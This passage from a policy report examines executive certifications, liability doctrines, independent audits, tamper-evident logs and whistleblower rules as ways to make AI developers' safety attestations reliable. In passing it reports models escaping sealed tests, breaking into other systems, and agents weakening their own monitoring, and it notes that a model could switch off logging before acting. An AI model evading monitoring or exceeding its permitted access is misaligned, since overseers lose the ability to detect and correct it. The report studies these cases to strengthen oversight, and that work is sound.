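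The settlements put little pressure on individual signers, because the companies normally pay. But under rules the Defense Department began phasing into contracts in November 2025, a senior "affirming official" must personally affirm each year that the contractor still meets the security requirements. The contractor must also keep the evidence behind its assessment for six years.

### The software form that Washington made optional

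The federal government also tried a certificate for software after the SolarWinds hack, which had reached several agencies. In March 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a form for a software company's chief executive, or someone with authority to bind the company, to attest that the company consistently followed certain secure development practices. These included protecting the systems it used to build software and checking its code for vulnerabilities.

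The statement had no general knowledge qualifier, but the form warned only that willfully false information could be a crime. A company that could not attest to every practice could identify the gaps and give the agency buying its software a plan for fixing them, an option much like New York's acknowledgment. A company could also submit an approved outside assessment instead of relying on its own.

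The form's main weakness was that companies did not normally have to attach evidence. In January 2025 President Biden ordered changes that would have required companies to submit supporting material for the agency to check. Attestations that failed the check would have gone to the Attorney General for possible action. President Trump cancelled that plan in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement for federal agencies to collect the forms, calling the process unproven and burdensome, though agencies may still ask for them.

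The critics had a reasonable point, because nobody had shown that the form made software safer. But the form was in general use for less than two years, the government ended the requirement without trying the version with evidence, and no prominent case against a signer resulted. Its record is therefore weak evidence about whether such certificates can work.

### The president of Acme Markets

Liability under all of these rules depends on a statement, but under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive who signed nothing and did not know about the violation.

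John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and again in March 1972 after a written warning. Park testified that he had asked the company's lawyer about the warning and learned that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. He thought he could have done nothing more constructive. A jury convicted him of five misdemeanors, and the court fined him $250.

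In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a food executive's conviction by six votes to three. It held that such executives have "a positive duty to seek out and remedy violations when they occur", as well as a duty to prevent them. Prosecutors must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, but not that he knew about it. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

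Park had some warning. The government had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse, and he conceded at trial that the repeated problem showed his system for keeping warehouses clean wasn't working perfectly. His position resembles that of an executive at an AI company whose staff report that they have dealt with one escaped model and then find another.

Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly, and mostly after serious harm. In 2007, three Purdue Pharma executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors over the company's false marketing of the painkiller OxyContin and agreed to pay a combined $34.5 million. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, were each sentenced to three months in prison after a 2010 salmonella outbreak made thousands ill. Their plea agreements stated that investigators had found nobody at the company who knew its eggs were contaminated.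 A federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

The doctrine applies only under certain public welfare laws, mainly those on food, drugs and medical devices. It could apply to the head of a company that sells AI software as a medical device, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates a crime of this kind.

### Britain's senior managers

Britain created a civil version of the same idea for its banks. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped responsibility for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The new rules, called the Senior Managers Regime, took effect in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

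Each senior manager has a signed statement of responsibilities, which the firm gives to the regulators. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. The regulators must prove that failure. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps, but Parliament dropped this requirement before the regime began.

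The regime also requires many firms to take reasonable steps to make sure that a new senior manager receives the information needed to do the job, including information about unresolved problems and regulators' concerns. That could help the hypothetical successor who signed a certificate each quarter without knowing that his predecessor had limited what staff could report.

The case of Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, shows what the test can require. In April 2018 TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, SABIS. The system failed, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Before the move, SABIS had told TSB in writing that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance of SABIS's readiness.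 This was partly because SABIS's statements about its own suppliers described what it expected rather than what they had done.

An assurance from the people who should have known didn't protect Abarca. Clarke, the invented executive who asked his head of security about incidents and was wrongly told there had been none, would have a good defense to fraud. But under the British test, a regulator would also ask whether that answer gave him enough reason to believe there had been no incidents.

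Cases like Abarca's are rare. In its first ten years the regime led to public penalties against only a handful of senior managers, and the largest concerned something the executive knew. In 2019 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, approved a letter that misled a regulator about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles and set his fine at about £1.1 million. Although the rule was designed for executives who claim ignorance, regulators have found it easier to punish a misleading statement about the signer's own life.

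### Where the uninformed executive stands

The table applies these rules to Baker, the invented executive who received empty incident reports every month and never asked how staff compiled them. This assumes that the reports were wrong and each rule covered the subject.

| Rule | What the executive states | State of mind required | Evidence to keep | Baker's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York cybersecurity rule | The company materially complied, or it did not | None specified | Supporting documents, for five years | Company liable; his own liability untested |
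| Facebook order | The program complies, and the company knows of no uncorrected material breach | None specified, but he may rely on listed papers | Records of compliance, including contrary documents, for five years | Probably safe if he read the papers |
| Cybersecurity assurance under the False Claims Act | The contractor meets the requirements, or has a stated score | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Assessment evidence for six years, under the new defense rules | Safe unless he was aware of a substantial risk |
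| Federal software form | The company follows listed practices | Willful falsehood, for the crime | Little specified | Safe |
| *Park* doctrine | Nothing | None | None set by the doctrine | Liable unless he was powerless to prevent the violation |
| Senior Managers Regime | What he is responsible for | Failure to take reasonable steps | Statements of responsibilities and handover material | Liable if a reasonable person in his job would have asked |

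Only the *Park* doctrine and the British regime clearly cover Baker himself, and both punish a failure to act rather than a false belief. New York's documentation rule comes close, because someone has to establish whether the reports were complete to support a certificate, and a file with nothing about this would be evidence against the company.

The two American rules that depend most on record-keeping use it differently. New York requires the company to collect evidence before it certifies, which can raise the detection rate. Under the Facebook order, the company must preserve contrary evidence, which mainly helps investigators later and does little if nobody wrote the problem down.

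### Does liability by position punish the blameless?

Critics object that a person may run a company carefully and still be convicted of a crime because of something a stranger did in a distant warehouse. Judge Arlen Beam made a version of this argument in his dissent in the DeCosters' case. He thought imprisoning them without proof of a guilty mind violated their right to due process.

Judge Raymond Gruender voted to uphold the sentences but interpreted *Park* more narrowly. In his view, the doctrine requires negligence, so it punishes executives for their own failure to prevent a violation, not for their employees' acts. This was fairly convincing on the facts, since the DeCosters had known of earlier positive salmonella tests in their barns. But executives can't rely on his reading with much confidence, because the third judge didn't adopt it and prosecutors don't accept that they must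 prove negligence.

The reasonable-steps test largely answers the objection, because an executive who took sensible precautions is not liable. Hindsight is still a danger, since after a disaster a regulator can nearly always think of another question the executive should have asked. Executives may respond by collecting documents to show that they were careful, which does not necessarily uncover problems.

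Another worry is that good people will refuse the job. Chancellor Allen made this argument about outside directors in *Caremark*, and it has some force for a chief information security officer, who signs New York's certificate but may not control the budget needed to make it true. New York partly addresses this by requiring the highest-ranking executive to sign too, so the person who controls the budget can't leave the risk to a subordinate.

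There is little evidence of an exodus in Britain. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individuals' behavior. Firms had a reason to answer their own regulator favorably, however, and the survey could not easily capture people who never applied. Many firms have complained mainly about how long regulators take to approve appointments. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed reforms intended to halve the regime's burden on firms, but kept the principle that senior managers are personally accountable.

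The size of the penalty also matters. Jailing someone for three months for negligence is much harder to justify than taking part of a large salary, and a regulator is more likely to impose a moderate fine. The objection is also weaker when the signer has an honest alternative. New York's signers can admit that the company fell short and explain how it will correct this, whereas Park's only defense was that he had been powerless.

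## What would make an AI developer's attestation worth relying on?

An AI developer's attestation would be much more worth relying on if the executive had to describe the search behind it and an outsider could check that search. Lawmakers can require the description by changing the wording of the certificate. Checking the search takes auditors, records that nobody can secretly alter, and employees who can safely report a false statement. Some of these safeguards already exist, mostly because particular companies agreed to them. Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of AI developers, and those don't start until 2028.

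### A certificate for models used inside the company

Suppose a state agency wants to know whether any model went out of control inside a company in the first quarter of 2027. The company's lawyers might offer this statement: "To my knowledge, no model acted outside its authorized limits between January and March."

The table sets out a longer certificate for the same quarter. No company uses it, no law requires it, and its figures are invented. It borrows from rules described earlier, including New York's requirement for supporting documents and SB 1047's proposed requirement for an account of the officer's checks.

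| Clause | What the signer states | Ignorance it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | "Attachment A lists every model that our staff, contractors or testing partners ran for us this quarter, including unreleased and early versions. These models account for 99% of the computing time we used." | Nobody told the signer that a model was in use |
| Search | "Software screened all 2 million runs for which we have records, looking for signs that a model reached a system it was not allowed to use. Staff read the 8,000 records it flagged and a random 3,000 of the rest." | Nobody looked |
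| Blind spots | "We have no records for a further 80,000 runs. Monitoring was off in one data center from 3 to 5 February. We have not searched one testing partner's records." | Nobody could have known, and the agency would not have realized it |
| Sub-certifiers | "The heads of security, training, testing and computing have each signed a statement about their own area. I attach all four unedited." | Someone knew, but the news never reached the signer |
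| Exceptions | "Attachment B describes two incidents, and every alert or staff warning still open when I signed, including suspected false alarms." | The signer avoided hearing about a warning |
| Correction | "If I or any of the four learn that this certificate is wrong, we will tell the agency within 72 hours." | The fact came out after the signature |
| Date | "This certificate is accurate as of 20 April 2027. It lapses on 20 July, or when we start using a model that is not listed." | The statement was true once and no longer is |

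Unlike the short version, the longer one has no knowledge qualifier, because it mostly describes what the company did, which it can verify. The signer does not promise that nothing else went wrong, because nobody could honestly promise that.

The agency can also work out how much assurance the search provides, which it could not have done from the short version. If staff would have recognized a problem but found none in the 3,000 random records, the agency can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2,000 of the unread records contain one, which is weak assurance.

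On 1 July 2026, this form would have required OpenAI's chief executive to list the 27 June alert, if staff still considered it open, and the head of testing to sign a statement covering the events of late May. It would not have revealed Anthropic's incidents, but a regulator who read the search clause could have asked for a wider search.

The form's main weakness is that a signer who barely looked can satisfy it by honestly saying so. Such admissions help an agency only if it acts on them, so it would need the power to order a better search. Setting a minimum search in advance is simpler, but companies would then tend to do only that much.

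### Who has asked for an officer's signature?

The most straightforward proposal is still the California Legislature's early draft of SB 1047, which required an annual certificate signed under penalty of perjury, and later proposals have required less.

Anthropic has proposed that each large developer name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for its safety framework. Before deploying a frontier model, the company would also have to confirm that it has put the framework into practice. This confirmation is close to a certificate, but the officer need not sign it. If "deploy" means release to outsiders, as it does in SB 53, the company would never have to give the confirmation for a model it keeps internal.

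Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants a named officer. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) also proposes confidential quarterly filings to a federal regulator about how far AI has taken over the developer's own research, with an extra filing within four business days of any material change. The proposal would penalize knowingly false statements, but it doesn't specify who signs the filings.

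Lawmakers now usually ask for the auditor's signature. Illinois requires the lead auditor to certify the results of each audit, and a bill in Congress would do the same. An auditor's signature is useful, but it can't replace the executive's, because the auditor sees what the company provides, while a chief executive can order staff to search everything.

### What an independent audit could add

In the earlier example of 1,000 company-quarters, 140 of the 940 clean certificates were wrong. If auditors found half of those 140 incidents, 70 of the remaining 870 clean certificates would be wrong, or 8% instead of 14.9%. This improvement depends on auditors looking in places the company didn't, because auditors who run the company's own filter over its logs may miss all 140 incidents.

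Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The paper, led by the auditing institute AVERI, describes four "AI Assurance Levels":

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and relies heavily on information the company supplies.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and has them examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
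- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less for granted. At Level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level was feasible when the paper came out in January 2026.

Even a good audit today can't rule out that the developer has deceived the auditor about something important. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate models and would gain from more demand for audits, but admitting this limitation does little to increase that demand.

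The paper also recommends that audit findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, because a company can change a model within days of the auditor's visit. The date clause in the model certificate applies the same idea to the executive's attestation.

Illinois's governor signed the first mandate for independent audits of AI developers on 6 July 2026. New York's legislature had passed a similar mandate in the RAISE Act, but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires independent audits.

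The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with one section of the law. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework and bans materially false or misleading safety statements, so the auditor should have to test some of the company's attestations. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would examine incidents mainly to check whether the developer kept the commitments about them in its framework.

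The Illinois auditor can see all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, but the law doesn't mention interviews. This omission could matter a great deal, because at OpenAI in June 2026, some of the best evidence was what a few employees knew.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would go further by giving auditors access to personnel and systems as well as records. It would also count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas the state laws count it only if someone is hurt. The break-ins of that summer would probably have counted under the bill.

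The bill would place heavier duties on the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access, and its lead assessor would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit or veto it first.

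Developers below that size would face only an annual check that they follow their own framework. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, that audit wouldn't closely examine whether the framework is any good, so a company with vague promises could pass easily. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit rules, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those the bill targets. Congress could therefore cancel the country's only audit mandate before the first audit takes place.

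California may try again with the Assure Act, a December proposal that would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026).

For now, outside evaluators see a developer's internal data only if the developer agrees, as Anthropic did with METR. In September, ARI (2026) and nineteen other organizations told Senate leaders that such voluntary arrangements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". METR's work shows that these arrangements can still give evaluators extensive access, but that a company can end them.

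### Logs and computing records

An auditor who arrives in May has to trust that nobody changed the records from February. A tamper-evident log deals with this problem using hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes its hash. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of the previous entry. If the company sends the latest hash to a regulator every day, it can't later rewrite an old entry without causing a mismatch with the hashes the regulator holds, and the regulator learns nothing about what the log contains.

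This proves that the company hasn't altered the log, but not that the log was complete. A model that switched off its monitoring before acting would leave a valid chain. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring in 2026. Software can make such a gap visible by writing an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened.

Computing records can help verify the inventory, though they are much better for detecting secret training than secret use. Suppose a developer used 500 million chip-hours in a quarter, roughly 230,000 chips running nonstop, and its listed models account for all but 1%, or 5 million chip-hours. Training a model large enough for SB 53 to cover would take about 70 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The unexplained 5 million would be too few for that, but enough to run an unlisted model on about 2,300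 chips all quarter.

Companies already keep records like these for their own purposes, but none of the three state laws requires a developer to reconcile them with a list of models. ARI's proposed quarterly filings would rely on measures an outsider can audit, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous research, and use the developer's own estimates only as a supplement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing.

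A tester could check a company's statements about how it trained a model by re-running part of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests this as a way to confirm that a developer used the behavior rules it declared. Such a check might have caught the accidents in which Google and Anthropic trained on models' written reasoning, if the tester had re-run one of the affected parts.

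### Employees who know better

Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish "covered employees" for reporting dangers, or use a contract to silence them. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

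California's general whistleblower law also protects all other employees who report a violation of law to the government, and a materially misleading safety statement now violates SB 53. Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observes that employees can therefore, for the first time, safely correct what their company has said about its safety framework, though only to the authorities. This is probably the most valuable part of the law for attestations.

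An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can award the employee's legal fees and order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An executive who has received those reports can't easily claim to be unaware of them. However, the duty to share doesn't apply to an officer accused in the report. This protects the employee, but a chief executive accused of hiding an incident could sign the next certificate without having read the accusation. Someone on the board would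 have to compare the report with the certificate.

SB 53's protections don't cover contractors or outside evaluators. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the process, according to the California Assembly's analysis. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by outside partners, so the people closest to those tests would have had no protection.

The danger must also meet the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law and AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. An employee who saw a model break into another company's systems would have to argue that the break-in revealed a much greater danger, or find a violation of the Act to report.

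Retaliation against an employee carries a state fine of at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat to the company. Nothing expressly protects an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency. An employee who reports anonymously may still be identified if only a few people could have known the fact, since the law doesn't forbid a company to look for the source.

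New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. But the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and dangers to even one person, so some workers may be better protected there than in California.

### Interviews and declarations between rivals

Researchers who study how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements assume that the government making a declaration may be lying, which is a more suspicious starting point than most regulators take.

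*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) identified ten methods and grouped them partly by whether the inspected country has to grant access. A later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give American and Chinese verification teams monitoring data, inspection results and registers as well as declarations, so the teams could compare each declaration with the other evidence.

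Interviews are among the cheaper ways to check an attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that employees may accidentally reveal a violation, and that people who agree on a lie may struggle to tell it convincingly. The *Mechanisms* paper rates interviews and whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year. It recommends holding interviews in neutral locations and guaranteeing interviewees' safety.

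No such agreement exists, and these are researchers' judgments rather than results, but the method would be easy to use in a domestic audit. An auditor could ask ten engineers separately, without a manager present, whether they had seen a model reach the internet from a sealed test. These interviews would probably have worked at OpenAI in June 2026, but not at Anthropic, where no employee knew it had happened.

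The table separates the checks in use from those that exist only on paper.

| Check | In use at the end of 2026 | Law passed, not yet in force | Proposed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Voluntary reviews, such as METR's | Illinois, from 2028 | FRONTIER Act, ARI's blueprint, Assure Act, White House accord |
| Officer's certificate on AI safety | None required | None | SB 1047's version, which the governor vetoed |
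| Logs and computing records | Companies' own records | None | Quarterly filings on computing, wider access for auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 and general state laws | None needed for SB 53 | Coverage of contractors and evaluators |
| Declarations and interviews between countries | None | None | Draft treaty and research papers |

### Would developers say less?

If every statement about risk can bring a penalty, a careful lawyer will advise executives to make fewer of them, because an executive who declines to discuss catastrophe on a podcast can't be accused of misleading anyone. The public would then lose warnings that executives now give voluntarily.

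Fear of penalties is less likely to keep a developer silent when the certificate is compulsory, because leaving it blank is also a violation. ARI's blueprint would also bar penalties for a truthful disclosure alone and for filing errors that a developer found and corrected in good faith. A regulator could still punish the conduct that the developer disclosed.

Setting a standard for interviews and blog posts is harder. The FRONTIER Act would forbid only knowing inaccuracies, and only in the reports that accompany a new model, so executives could still speculate elsewhere. But the word "knowingly" would also protect executives who didn't know their statements were inaccurate, a protection New York removed in March. A sensible rule would punish casual remarks only if the speaker knew they were false, but require reasonable grounds for anything in a certificate.

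Companies might also search less to have less to report. The search clause is the best answer to this problem, because a smaller search would appear on the form.

### Who would take the blame?

A compliance officer is a convenient person to blame, because a company can replace them without disrupting the business. If the law requires only one signature, a chief executive has a strong incentive to have someone else sign.

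Requiring the chief executive to sign too, as New York does for cybersecurity, prevents the easiest way of avoiding responsibility, which is to have only a subordinate sign. Illinois's audit requirement may help a little, because auditors must assess whether the developer has both designated and empowered senior staff to be responsible for its framework. An auditor could report that a safety chief had asked for more monitoring and been refused.

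Sub-certifiers need protection too. In the model certificate, each answers only for their own area, and the agency receives their statements unedited, so a head of security who listed a warning would have proof of having done so. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June made an honest mistake under pressure, and punishing them for it would lead their colleagues to write less down. Penalties should therefore depend on whether a person's statement was false or careless, not on whether their judgment about an alert turned out to be right.

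### Would certificates give away secrets?

A full account of an incident might reveal how a model got past a defense. A list of unreleased models and where they run would interest competitors and foreign spies, and a government office holding such lists for every developer would be an obvious target for hackers.

Most of the model certificate isn't sensitive in this way. A rival learns very little from the number of runs a company searched. The attachments are more sensitive, but there are several ways to limit who sees them. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises without copying or removing anything. SB 53 allows redactions in published documents, but the developer must generally describe and justify each one and keep the original for five years. The draft treaty would make leaks by verification staff a crime.

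Software might eventually read some of the material for the auditor. The *Mechanisms* paper describes an "Evaluation Bot", an AI system that would examine sensitive data and release only a harmless final answer, and estimates that this is one to four years away. The auditor would then have to trust the bot, which is awkward when the auditor is checking whether AI systems behave properly.

Secrecy can keep officials from seeing the part of an audit report that they most need. The Illinois law, for example, entitles the state only to a redacted copy, and the developer chooses the redactions, within limits. A better rule would make the summary public and let a few cleared officials read the full report.

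### Auditors who need the client's money

Accountants paid by the companies they checked missed some of the largest frauds in American history. Auditors paid by AI developers would have the same incentive to go easy on their clients, and perhaps a stronger one, because there are so few developers to work for.

Illinois bans financial ties between an auditor and the developer it audits, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year, so an auditor could keep the work by being lenient, even without any improper payment.

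ARI would route fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotate auditors, and cap the share of revenue that an auditor may earn from one developer. ARI says the cap should reflect the size of the market. If only five companies need audits, a specialist firm that audited all of them equally would earn 20% of its revenue from each, so it could not meet a cap of 15%.

The stronger safeguard in ARI's proposal is to have two parties examine the same risks. Government examiners would do all the work at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market for AI auditing exists yet. If one emerges, each developer would eventually choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, so an auditor who went easy on a client would risk being caught.

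Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its license if a developer it had assessed failed to control catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to report too many problems rather than too few. Over-reporting is the safer error, though it could make the important problems harder to notice.

None of these rules increases the number of people who understand the technology. Ziosi and twelve others (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators. The report's list of contributors shows how small the field is. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period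 for people who move in either direction between auditing and the industry, which would make auditors more independent but reduce their number for a few years.
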